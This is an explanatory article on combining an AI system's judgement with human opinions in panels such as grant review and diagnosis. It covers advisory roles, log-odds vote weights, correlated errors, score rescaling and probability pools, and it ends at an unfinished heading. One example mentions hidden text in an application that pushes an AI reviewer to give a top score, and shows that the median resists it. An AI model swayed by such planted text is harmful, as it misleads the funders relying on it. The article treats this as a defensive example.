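# Combining an AI System's Judgement with Several Human Opinions in Group Decisions

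## What does it mean to count an AI among the judges?

Hospitals, exam boards, research funders and forecasting groups have long collected several opinions on a case before deciding it, and many now also collect an AI system's opinion. A panel is the set of people, with or without an AI system, whose judgements on one case go into a single decision. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure, such as a majority vote or an average, that combines those judgements into one result. An AI's judgement can enter a panel in several ways, and the same opinions can lead to different decisions depending on which way the organisation chooses.

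Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, and an AI system each score a grant proposal from 1 to 6, where 6 is best. A, B and the AI give it a 5. C gives it a 2 and objects strongly because the project needs patient records from a hospital registry, and C, who has worked with that registry, is sure it will not release them.

Before using these scores, the funder has to decide what each judge submits, who sees whose answer and when, how to combine the answers, and who acts if they conflict. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, describes its long-standing procedure for all-human panels in its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). At least three reviewers write critiques and enter preliminary scores from 1 to 9. The review group generally discusses only the applications in the top half. Every member, including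 those who wrote no critique, then enters a final score, and NIH averages the scores. Staff consider the average, the critiques and their institute's priorities when they propose a funding plan, and the institute's leaders decide. An AI could be added at almost any of these steps.

### What each judge reports

The simplest report is a yes or no, such as "fund" or "reject", or "tumour" or "no tumour". Such reports are easy to count, but C's firm objection and a colleague's mild doubt are both recorded as "no".

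A score keeps some of that strength, but different judges use the same scale differently. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six AI models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. In one engineering call, the human reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while those of the best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of only 0.29. A 4 in that call was therefore slightly below average for a human reviewer but more than two standard deviations below average for the model, which makes it a very harsh score.

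A probability, such as "a 30% chance that the registry releases the records", means the same thing whatever the judge's habits, and anyone can later test it against what happened.

Rankings put options in order. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how the funder had an AI pick the stronger proposal in more than a thousand head-to-head comparisons, then turned the results into one list with the Elo formula used to rate chess players. Some rankings also record distances between options. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, uses a notation for diagnosis in which higher numbers mean less plausible, so a doctor might give flu a 0, a cold a 1 and pneumonia a 5. An ordinary ranking, without such distances, is enough for a funder with money for exactly fifteen projects, but it doesn't show whether the fifteenth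 is any good.

### Four roles for the AI

The AI is an adviser when a person sees its answer and then makes the final decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, call this the dominant approach. Stanford Impact Labs used a version of it, showing AI reports to its decision makers shortly before they fixed a shortlist. In the grant example, the AI's 5 has no weight of its own. A programme officer reads three human scores averaging 4.0, reads the AI's assessment, and makes up her mind about C's objection. When people see the AI's answer matters a good deal. Karge and colleagues distinguish "AI-first" assistance, where the person sees the recommendation from the start, from "AI-follow" assistance, where the person forms a preliminary view before seeing it. If C had seen the AI's 5 before scoring, the 2 might have been a 3, and the officer would not have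 learned how strongly C felt.

As an independent voter, the AI has its own vote. Independent voters, human or AI, reach their judgements without seeing what the others have concluded. With the AI's vote, the proposal wins by three votes to one, or, if the funder averages scores, gets 4.25 instead of 4.0. If the funding line is 4.2, the AI's score turns a rejection into a grant. Whether its vote should count as much as a reviewer's and whether a 5 from the AI means the same as a 5 from B are separate questions.

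An AI can also serve as a check, where its answer matters only because it may lead to a further human opinion. Berger and colleagues study a simple form in which one person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Suppose the funder draws its first reviewer at random. If it draws A or B, the AI agrees and the proposal is funded after one human review. If it draws C, the AI disagrees, so the funder brings in A or B, who sides with the AI. The proposal is funded every time, and in two draws out of three nobody hears about the registry.

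A check can work in only one direction. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, uses AI models to pick out biomedical proposals that look unlikely to succeed. Two people then look at each of these proposals, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes on to full review. A favourable verdict from the AI has no effect, so the proposal with the doubtful registry would go to reviewers as usual.

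Finally, the AI can take part in the discussion, where its reasons matter as much as its score. For example, C tells the others about the registry, and A asks the AI whether the application names any other source of records. The AI finds none, and A and B then decide whether to lower their scores. The panel still needs a way to reach a decision, usually a fresh vote, and the funder has to say whether the AI may revise its score too. Researchers have studied how well such discussions work in a separate empirical literature.

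Some funders do not allow an AI to judge proposals at all. The European Research Council, in ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbids its reviewers to obtain any assessment of a proposal's merit from an AI, even one that runs privately on their own computer, because it regards judging merit as a task reviewers may not delegate. At the other extreme, the AI is the only judge. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a network of academics, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them. After protests, CRANE agreed to redo the review, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

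### Questions with an answer, and questions without

Berger and colleagues could test their rule on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest because each question has an answer that somebody can look up afterwards. A biopsy can show whether a patient had a tumour, for example, and later events show whether a forecast came true.

Which project deserves money is a different sort of question, because no later event would show which choice was correct. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two imaginary applicants. One wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, and has no dataset, no accepted measure of success and no partner. The other proposes similar work on a widely used English-language system, and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the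 English project more feasible. But if panels always do so, the lack of past research on the small language will keep it poorly studied.

Thelwall and colleagues point out that grading such decisions by results would be unfair to good ideas that fail through bad luck, such as a vaccine with unforeseen side effects. Experts do not supply an agreed answer either. Sandström and Thelwall (2026) report in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* that correlations between two reviewers of the same grant applications often fall between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They attribute this more to reviewers giving different weight to originality, feasibility and track record than to incompetence.

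Research on AI in grant review therefore mostly measures agreement with people. In the British data, two reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the best model's scores and an individual reviewer's. Among members of the final panels the gap was much wider, 0.38 against 0.14. The models were small enough to run in a secure environment and saw only two sections of each application, so a leading current system with the full text might well do better. *ReviewerToo* (2025) tested how often an AI's accept-or-reject judgements on 1,963 papers matched the decisions of a machine-learning conference. The AI matched 81.8% of the time and the average human reviewer 83.9%, but the human reviewers had helped to make those decisions. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, announced a trial in September 2026 that will also compare what an AI would have concluded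 about past applications with the decisions people made, so an AI could do well by copying a panel's bad habits.

The defence of these tests is that nothing better exists. Thelwall and colleagues treat the average expert score as the closest practical approximation to a right answer, while acknowledging that nobody can tell how good the experts are. Using the average this way seems fair for checking whether an AI is badly wrong, but it cannot show that an AI is better than the panel, because any disagreement with the panel counts as a mistake.

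Many real disagreements include both questions that have an answer and questions that don't. A telephone call might establish whether the registry will release its records, but there is no answer to whether the project would be worth the money if the records were released.

### Measuring the judges

When a question has a correct answer, a judge's accuracy is the share of cases the judge gets right, but this measure can mislead. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a judge who calls every scan clear is right 90% of the time but misses every patient who is ill. It therefore helps to count false positives (a "yes" when the correct answer is no) separately from false negatives (a "no" when the correct answer is yes).

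Wrongly accepting a proposal and wrongly rejecting one are seldom equally serious errors. At the "la Caixa" Foundation, passing a weak proposal to reviewers wastes some of their time, whereas discarding a strong one loses the project, so a single doubt about discarding a proposal is enough to keep it in. In the foundation's 2023 call, the AI flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and human reviewers put 35 of them back. One of those reached the interview stage but did not win funding. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026), in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, raise the same worry about early screening in a national programme, where a good proposal that is screened out never reaches the experts who might have recognised its merit.

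Error correlation is the degree to which two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose A, B and C each get eight cases out of ten right and the AI gets nine. Their errors might fall in either of these ways:

| | Errors on different cases | Errors on the same cases |
|---|---|---|
| A is wrong on | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| B is wrong on | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| C is wrong on | 5, 6 | 1, 2 |
| The AI is wrong on | 7 | 1 |
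| The majority of the three people is wrong on | none | 1, 2 |
| All four are wrong on | none | 1 |

Each judge has the same accuracy in both columns, but a majority vote of the people is always right in the left column and no better than A alone in the right column. All four judges agree on case 1 in the right column, so a rule triggered by disagreement would not apply. Independent errors fall between these extremes. Two people who are each wrong 20% of the time would both be wrong on 4% of cases by chance.

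Something like case 1 happened at the "la Caixa" Foundation. In a trial alongside its 2022 call, the AI flagged one proposal for removal and two reviewers confirmed it, but the ordinary process funded the proposal. The project looked unlike the usual winners. The models had learned from past reviews and both reviewers had sat on past selection committees, so they may have shared a blind spot. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that people feel some pull to agree when they know an algorithm has rejected something.

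AI systems also share errors with one another. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written proposals similar marks, around 3.5, while two AI reviewers from different companies both scored the AI-written ones about a point higher. If a funder already had one of these systems on its panel, adding the other for a second opinion would have introduced much the same bias again.

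Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often that judge is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A strong objection from C deserves extra attention if C's strong objections have usually proved right, and much less if C objects strongly to everything.

### A standard panel

Examples of these quantities use a standard panel of three people, who are each right 80% of the time, and an AI that is right 90% of the time. The panel answers yes-or-no questions, and each member is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. The members' errors are independent unless stated otherwise.

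A majority vote of the three people is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. This 89.6% accuracy is slightly below the AI's 90%. Complementarity means that the combined panel is more accurate than both the people alone and the AI alone, which here requires beating 90%.

This panel could split on a checkable question as it did on the grant, with A, B and the AI on one side and C on the other. The probability that the three are right and C is wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1152, and the probability that they are wrong and C is right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0032. C is therefore right in 0.0032 / 0.1184, or about 2.7%, of such splits.

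That figure depends heavily on the votes being independent. If A and B had read the AI's answer first and copied it, their votes would add no evidence. The two possibilities would then be that the AI is right and C is wrong (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18) or that C is right and the AI is wrong (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). C's chance of being right would rise to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%, even though the vote is still three to one.

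## How much weight should the AI's vote carry?

The obvious starting point is to give the AI one vote, like everyone else. The mathematical argument for equal votes comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who worked out in 1785 how often a jury's majority would be right. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

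The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A few tosses may mislead, but over many tosses the true side almost always comes up more often. If each person is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three people, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine. But when voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate.

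The standard panel does not meet the first condition, because the AI is right 90% of the time and each person 80%. It also has four voters, so it can tie. If everyone has one vote and the panel tosses a coin after a tie, it is right 92.0% of the time. But a coin toss makes no use of the fact that the AI's side is right in 69% of those ties.

### Weights from Bayes' rule

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found that the best rule for combining judges of unequal accuracy is a weighted vote in which a judge who is right with probability p gets the log-odds weight ln(p/(1−p)). This result assumes that the judges are independent, their accuracies are known, and the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand.

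The proof takes a few lines. A judge with accuracy p votes yes with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1−p if it is no. By Bayes' rule, a yes vote therefore multiplies the odds of yes by p/(1−p), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. When errors are independent, the factors for all the judges simply multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

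ln(odds of yes) = total weight of the yes voters − total weight of the no voters

Yes is the more probable answer whenever the first total is larger. A rule that picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes makes the fewest errors of any rule that uses only the votes.

On the standard panel, a person's odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the AI's are 9 to 1, so a person's vote has a weight of ln 4 = 1.39 and the AI's has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. If A, B and the AI vote against C, the odds in their favour are 4 × 4 × 9 ÷ 4, or 36 to 1, which gives C the same 2.7% chance of being right as before. The AI's vote outweighs one person's, but two people who agree outweigh the AI. The odds in their favour are 16 to 9, so they are right in 64% of such conflicts.

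When all three people vote, the AI's side wins every two–two split, so the AI loses only when all three vote against it. The panel is right if the AI and at least one person are right, or if the AI is wrong and all three people are right. The probability of this is 0.9 × 0.992 + 0.1 × 0.512 = 0.944, so the weights raise the panel's accuracy from 92.0% to 94.4%.

A more accurate AI needs more people against it before it loses:

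| AI's accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight | Agreeing people (at 80%) needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 2 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 3 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 4 |

The AI outweighs two agreeing people once its odds of being right pass 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, an accuracy of 16/17 or 94.1%. It outweighs three once its odds pass 64 to 1, an accuracy of 64/65 or 98.5%. Beyond that point, no combination of the three people's votes can change the result, so the best rule is to follow the AI.

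In a group of people, too, the best rule can be to let the most accurate member decide alone. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show this with three people whose accuracies are 55%, 60% and 70%. If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, simple majority voting becomes best. Training the people better, or adding a fourth person, could likewise let human votes sometimes outweigh the vote of a very accurate AI.

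Votes that cannot change the decision may still be worth collecting, because they can show how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and three people who are each right 80% of the time all disagree with it. If their errors are independent, the odds in the AI's favour drop to 99 to 64, so it has only a 61% chance of being right. A hospital could use this information to decide whether to order another test.

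It also follows that, among equally accurate judges, only the margin of votes matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 AI advisers that are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. If only two such advisers voted and they agreed, they would be as reliable as that eight-to-six majority.

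### Rare conditions and costly mistakes

In the proof, yes and no were equally likely before anybody voted. If they are not, the panel starts with the odds given by the base rate, which is how common a yes is, and multiplies them by a factor for each vote. Suppose 100 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A "tumour" vote from the AI alone raises them only to even. If the AI and one person see a tumour and the other two people don't, the votes multiply the starting odds by 9 × 4 ÷ 16 = 2.25, and the chance of a tumour is 20%. A panel that wants the fewest errors should call that scan clear, although the same votes would favour a tumour if the odds had started even. To reach a "tumour" verdict, the panel would need "tumour" votes from the AI and at least two of the people.

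But the fewest errors may be the wrong aim, since missing a tumour is worse than ordering a needless biopsy. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should call a tumour whenever its chance is above 1 in 10. The 20% scan then goes for a biopsy. In this example the higher cost of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of tumours, and the panel is back to the rule it used at even odds. In general, with c for the ratio of the two costs, the panel should say yes when:

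weight of yes voters − weight of no voters > ln(odds of no before the vote) − ln(c)

Shapley and Grofman point out that each person's weight stays the same, and only the majority needed for a yes changes. The "la Caixa" Foundation's single-doubt rule works this way, with a very low threshold for keeping proposals in.

Using a single accuracy figure also means assuming that a judge errs equally often in both directions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that Condorcet took each juror to be as likely to convict an innocent person as to free a guilty one, but many real judges lean one way. Suppose an AI catches 95% of tumours but correctly clears only 85% of healthy scans. Its "tumour" vote multiplies the odds of a tumour by 0.95/0.15, or 6.3, whereas its "clear" vote divides them by 0.85/0.05, or 17. Two people who agree, each 80% accurate on both kinds of scan,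 shift the odds by a factor of 16. The AI should therefore outweigh two people who disagree with it when it calls a scan clear, but not when it reports a tumour, so the panel needs two weights for it.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that remain, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room. If the evidence misleads most people in 5% of cases, a panel of thousands will still be wrong about 5% of the time.

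In a simple model, the three people on the standard panel learned from the same textbook. On each case, each person follows the textbook with probability π and otherwise relies on their own judgement. The textbook is right 80% of the time, as are the people. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the correlation between any two people's votes is then π², so if they follow the textbook half the time, the correlation is 0.25.

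Each person is still right 80% of the time, but their majority is right only 84.8% of the time instead of 89.6%. All three are right together in 59.6% of cases and wrong together in 4.4%. When the three agree, the odds that they are right are about 13.5 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 for independent judges. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent judges. An AI whose errors are unrelated to the textbook would outweigh all three at an accuracy of 93.1% instead of 98.5%.

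An AI that is right 90% of the time should still lose when all three people vote against it, but the people are right in only 60% of those cases, compared with 88% if their judgements were independent. Under the best rule, the whole panel's accuracy is 92.0%, down from 94.4% with independent judgements.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how correlated people's errors are on a task in which they had to say how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The measure is the number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k−1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten people counted as between four and six independent ones. These were ordinary annotators, and Kohli estimated the figure by drawing answers from the pooled responses instead of following individuals. Doctors from the same medical school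 could easily make more correlated errors.

AI models did worse on this measure. Nine models from seven companies amounted to just over two independent votes. On one set of 1,000 questions, their majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 percentage points. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences that the models read one way and most people read another. This probably doesn't explain all of them, because even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models amounted to fewer than three independent votes.

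Using AI models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's data, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all paired models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models also shared errors with decision models, a different kind of AI judge. Most of the models in these studies are now old, but the trend with accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

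Shapley and Grofman suggest treating correlated judges as a bloc. The bloc settles on one answer by its own best rule, and that answer gets a weight based on the bloc's accuracy. This suits several similar AI models, because they would otherwise collect several votes for one opinion. The method works less well for the three textbook readers. As a bloc they are right 84.8% of the time, so the AI would always overrule them and the panel would be right 90% of the time, two percentage points below the best rule. Accuracy falls because the method treats a two–one vote within the bloc as if it were unanimous.

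### Estimating accuracy from past cases

So far the accuracies have been known, but in practice an organisation has to estimate them, and small samples can be badly misleading. Suppose it has checked each judge on 20 past cases. A person whose true accuracy is 80% will often get between 14 and 18 right, which gives an estimated weight between 0.85 and 2.20. With 18 right, the person looks as good as the AI. The AI has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right, and the formula would then give it an infinite weight.

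Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, compare ways of setting weights from estimated accuracy. The plain method puts the estimated accuracy into the log-odds formula. A more cautious method uses the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight, which can never exceed 0.5. A third adds a few imaginary past cases to each record. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a judge who got k of m cases right has the weight ln((k+1)/(m−k+1)), so a perfect record on 20 cases gives ln 21, or about 3.04.

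They tested these rules on simulated panels of five judges. In one test, they chose accuracies that would expose the cautious rule's weakness, and the plain method overtook it after about 13 past cases per judge. In another, they drew each judge's accuracy at random from between 0 and 100%, and the plain method needed about 60 cases per judge to overtake the cautious rule. The rule with imaginary cases did best throughout the second test, but they had given it the exact distribution of accuracies, which no real organisation would know. Half of the judges in that test were also worse than a coin toss, and few real panels are so mixed.

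It takes more than 2,000 checked cases to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that an AI that is right 95% of the time is above the 94.1% threshold.

One response is to count everyone equally instead of estimating weights. Economists who combine numerical forecasts have long found that a simple average is often more accurate than one with weights estimated from past performance, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives Smith and Wallis's (2009) explanation that if the ideal weights are nearly equal, errors in estimating them can reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites work by Elliott that found the possible gains from weighting are often too small to make up for those errors. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) disputes the role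 of estimation error, and argues that variation in the underlying forecasts can easily be much larger than the difference that weights make, so a test that finds no benefit from weighting may be unable to detect one.

These explanations fit best when the judges are similar, but an AI may be much better than the people beside it. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, consider five experts with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. With equal votes, the group is right 82% of the time. The ideal weights let the best expert decide alone, which raises this to 90%. Weights based on how often each expert agrees with a supervisor who is right only 60% of the time still give 89.8%.

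Rough weights work because many sets of weights produce the same decisions. If three people are each right 80% of the time, the same rule is best for any AI accuracy between 80% and 98.5%: the AI's side wins ties, and only all three people together can overrule it. To use that rule, an organisation needs to know that the AI is more accurate than each person but not almost perfect, which a few hundred cases can often establish. Equal votes fall further behind this rule as the AI improves. With an AI at 97%, the rule is right 97.8% of the time, while equal votes with a coin toss for ties are right 93.7% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

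### Accuracy that varies with the case and the date

An AI's average accuracy can hide large differences between types of case. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones, and one case in seven is rare. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which gives a weight of 2.20. Its weight should be 2.94 on common cases, enough to outweigh two people who agree, but only 0.41 on rare cases, too little to outweigh one person.

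The same problem arises with the human votes in the grant example, where only C is known to have worked with the registry. If A, B and the AI kept their usual accuracies on whether the registry will release its records, C would have to be right 99.3% of the time to outweigh them. But A and B may know nothing about the registry, in which case their accuracy on this point is 50% and their weight is zero. If the AI knows nothing either, C should prevail with any accuracy above 50%. The funder would be wrong to use the weight that C earned on grant proposals in general.

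*Learning to Collaborate* (Jie, 2025) describes a system that sets new weights for every case, using a description of the case and a learned profile of each person and AI model. For instance, it could give a botanist more weight on a picture of a plant. The system beat earlier methods at classifying images and detecting hate speech, but it needs many past cases with known answers to learn from. A small panel could more easily keep separate records for two or three broad types of case, though each record would be shorter and its estimates less certain.

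Records also go out of date, especially for AI systems, since a new version may be much better than the one the organisation tested. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) presents methods that adjust the weights as results come in. These methods also cover questions with more than two possible answers, where log-odds weights are no longer guaranteed to be best. However, the paper's model assumes that each judge's average accuracy is fixed, so it does not cover a sudden upgrade.

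The imaginary cases in Berend and Kontorovich's rule suggest a way to combine an AI's old record with its new one. Suppose the old version of an AI got 180 of 200 cases right and the new one gets 49 of its first 50. If the hospital pools the two records, the AI's odds are 229 to 21, or about 11 to 1, and two agreeing people still outvote it. If the hospital counts the old record as only 18 successes and 2 failures, the odds are 67 to 3, or about 22 to 1, and the AI outvotes them. The hospital has to decide how far to discount the old record by judging how much the new version differs from the old, before it has enough new results to be sure.

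## How are scores, probabilities and rankings combined?

A weighted vote counts only which side each judge took, so C's score of 2 on the grant proposal becomes a vote against, no matter how strongly C objects. Scores, probabilities and rankings keep more of what the judges know, but to combine them, a panel needs some assurance that different judges mean the same thing by the same number.

### Putting scores on one scale

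Many panels average their scores, as the NIH does. They can also give more weight to the more accurate judges. If the judges' errors are independent and don't lean consistently high or low, the best weight for each judge is inversely proportional to the variance of that judge's errors. A judge whose errors are typically half as large as another's therefore gets four times the weight.

A plain average is misleading when people and the AI use the scale differently, as they did in the British engineering call. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal a 5 and the best model gives it a 4. The average is 4.67, a fairly good score, even though the 4 is 2.4 standard deviations below the model's own average. One remedy is to replace the AI's score with the score that is the same number of standard deviations below the human average. Human scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so the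 replacement is 4.37 − 2.4 × 0.82, or 2.4, and the panel's average drops to 4.1.

This remedy assumes that the AI tells good proposals from bad ones about as well as a person does. If its scores bunch together because it can hardly tell the proposals apart, stretching them mostly magnifies random errors. A more cautious method predicts the score a person would give, based on past proposals that both have scored. It multiplies the adjustment by the correlation between the two sets of scores. In the British data, the average correlation between the best model and a single reviewer was 0.19, so the AI's 4 becomes 4.37 − 0.19 × 2.4 × 0.82, or 4.0. The cautious method suits a panel with no separate evidence that the AI judges well. But it takes human scores as the standard, so if the AI is the better judge, the method discards much of the useful information in its scores.

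The median, or middle score, protects a panel against one extreme rater. Suppose three reviewers give an application 2, 3 and 3, and hidden text in the application makes the AI give it a 6. The mean rises from 2.7 to 3.5, but the median stays at 3. However, a well-founded extreme score has no effect either. In the grant example, the median is 5 with or without the AI, and it would still be 5 if C had given a 1. The median is also less precise than the mean when nothing has gone wrong. For three equally good judges whose errors follow a bell curve, the variance of the median's error is about 35% larger than the mean's.

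Neither the mean nor the median removes an error that most of the judges share. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, had language models repeat an experiment in which people rated how likely news headlines were to be real. In some headlines the experimenters had swapped one group for another, such as women for men. Majority voting raised accuracy from 55% for individual people to 61.1%, and from 61% for individual models to 65.2%. Only a minority of the individual models had a measurable gender bias, but the models' average had one, probably because averaging cancelled the random errors that had hidden a shared bias.

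Adding people to groups of models helped, but sometimes only in larger groups. When Abels and Lenaerts chose the models at random and took simple averages, small mixed groups did better than groups of people but worse than groups of models, while larger mixed groups did better than both. When they chose the best models, mixed groups did better than the models alone. Weights that varied with the type of headline raised accuracy further, and in mixed groups they also reduced the biases until they were no longer statistically significant.

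### Two ways to pool probabilities

Suppose the funder asks the four judges for the probability that the registry will release its records. A and B answer 70%, the AI answers 80%, and C answers 5%.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives 56%. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead:

ln(pooled odds) = w₁ ln(odds from judge 1) + w₂ ln(odds from judge 2) + …

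where the weights add up to 1. The four judges' odds are 2.33, 2.33, 4 and 0.053 to 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the fourth root of their product, about 1.03 to 1, or 51%.

The two pools differ most when somebody is nearly certain. If C lowers the 5% to 1%, the linear pool hardly moves, from 56% to 55%, but the logarithmic pool falls from 51% to 41%. If C says 0%, the logarithmic pool gives 0% whatever anyone else says, so a panel that uses it should not accept answers of exactly 0% or 100%. This sensitivity is useful if C's near-certainties have usually proved right, because 1% (odds of 1 to 99) is a much stronger claim than 5% (odds of 1 to 19). If judges give extreme answers carelessly, the linear pool is safer, and the median, here 70%, is safer still.

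The logarithmic pool also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose the registry sends an encouraging reply, and everyone agrees that it doubles the odds. The linear pool gives 66% if the judges revise their answers before the panel pools them, but 72% if the panel pools the old answers and then doubles the odds. The logarithmic pool gives 67% either way.

Both pools are averages, so neither can produce a more confident estimate than the most confident judge's. This limit is appropriate when the judges all reason from the same evidence. But if all four say 70%, each based on separate evidence, and the chance was 50% before any of them looked, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds to give nearly 30 to 1, or 97%. This is the same calculation as in the logarithmic pool, except that each judge has a weight of 1 instead of a quarter. Most real panels share some of their evidence, so their best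 weights lie between these values, and past cases can help to find them.

### Learning what each judge's confidence is worth

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a model that learns from past cases how to combine one person's confidence with one AI's. They tested it on pictures of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens, distorted to make them hard to recognise. The 145 participants chose a label for each picture and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks gave a probability for every label.

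The model assumes that the person and the network each have a hidden score for every label. The correct label tends to score higher than the others, by a margin that depends on the ability of the person or network. The two sets of scores can be correlated, and ρ measures how strongly. The network's probabilities reveal its hidden scores directly, whereas the person's label and confidence rating give only a rough indication of theirs. The researchers estimated the margins, ρ and the other unknowns from pictures with known labels. For a new picture, the model uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label given both reports. If a person says "bear" with low confidence and the network gives "dog" 50% and "bear" 45%, the model may well choose "bear", because the network rated it almost as probable as "dog".

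Confidence helped most on hard pictures. On the most distorted ones, combining only the labels chosen by a person and a network gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, while adding the network's probabilities instead raised it to 70.7%. With both, and a correction for each judge's typical mistakes on particular labels, accuracy reached 74.8%. On the least distorted pictures, the same additions raised accuracy only from 89.5% to 93.3%. The network's confidence raised accuracy more than the person's, probably in part because it covered all 16 labels. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people, so a network usually added more new information than a second person.

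Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced this model with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For a choice between two options, with one person and one AI, it is:

ln(odds of option 1) = β₀ + β₁ × person's signed confidence + β₂ × AI's signed confidence

Confidence is positive if the judge picks option 1 and negative if the judge picks option 2. The weights come from past cases, and each further judge adds a term. Suppose both judges report confidence from 0 to 100, β₀ is zero, and the weights are 0.02 for the person and 0.03 for the AI. If the person picks option 1 with confidence 80 and the AI picks option 2 with confidence 40, the sum is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, which gives option 1 a 60% chance. If the AI's confidence were 60, the sum would be −0.2 and option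 2 would win. If the judges always reported the same confidence, the formula would become an ordinary weighted vote.

The test used 100 pairs of neuroscience abstracts. One abstract in each pair was the published version, and in the other GPT-4 had changed the results. The participants, 171 neuroscience experts, chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence. Three Llama 2 language models chose the version whose wording they predicted better, and how much better they predicted it served as their confidence. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding one person improved all seven possible teams of models. The regression also beat the Bayesian model on all three pairs of a person and a language model, and it ran in seconds instead of 12 to 13 days.

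Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Yáñez and colleagues left out stronger models because a person might have nothing to add to a far superior one. They also tested only one person at a time. The formula could easily include terms for several people, but a panel would need enough past cases to estimate a weight for each person.

### When the AI is too sure

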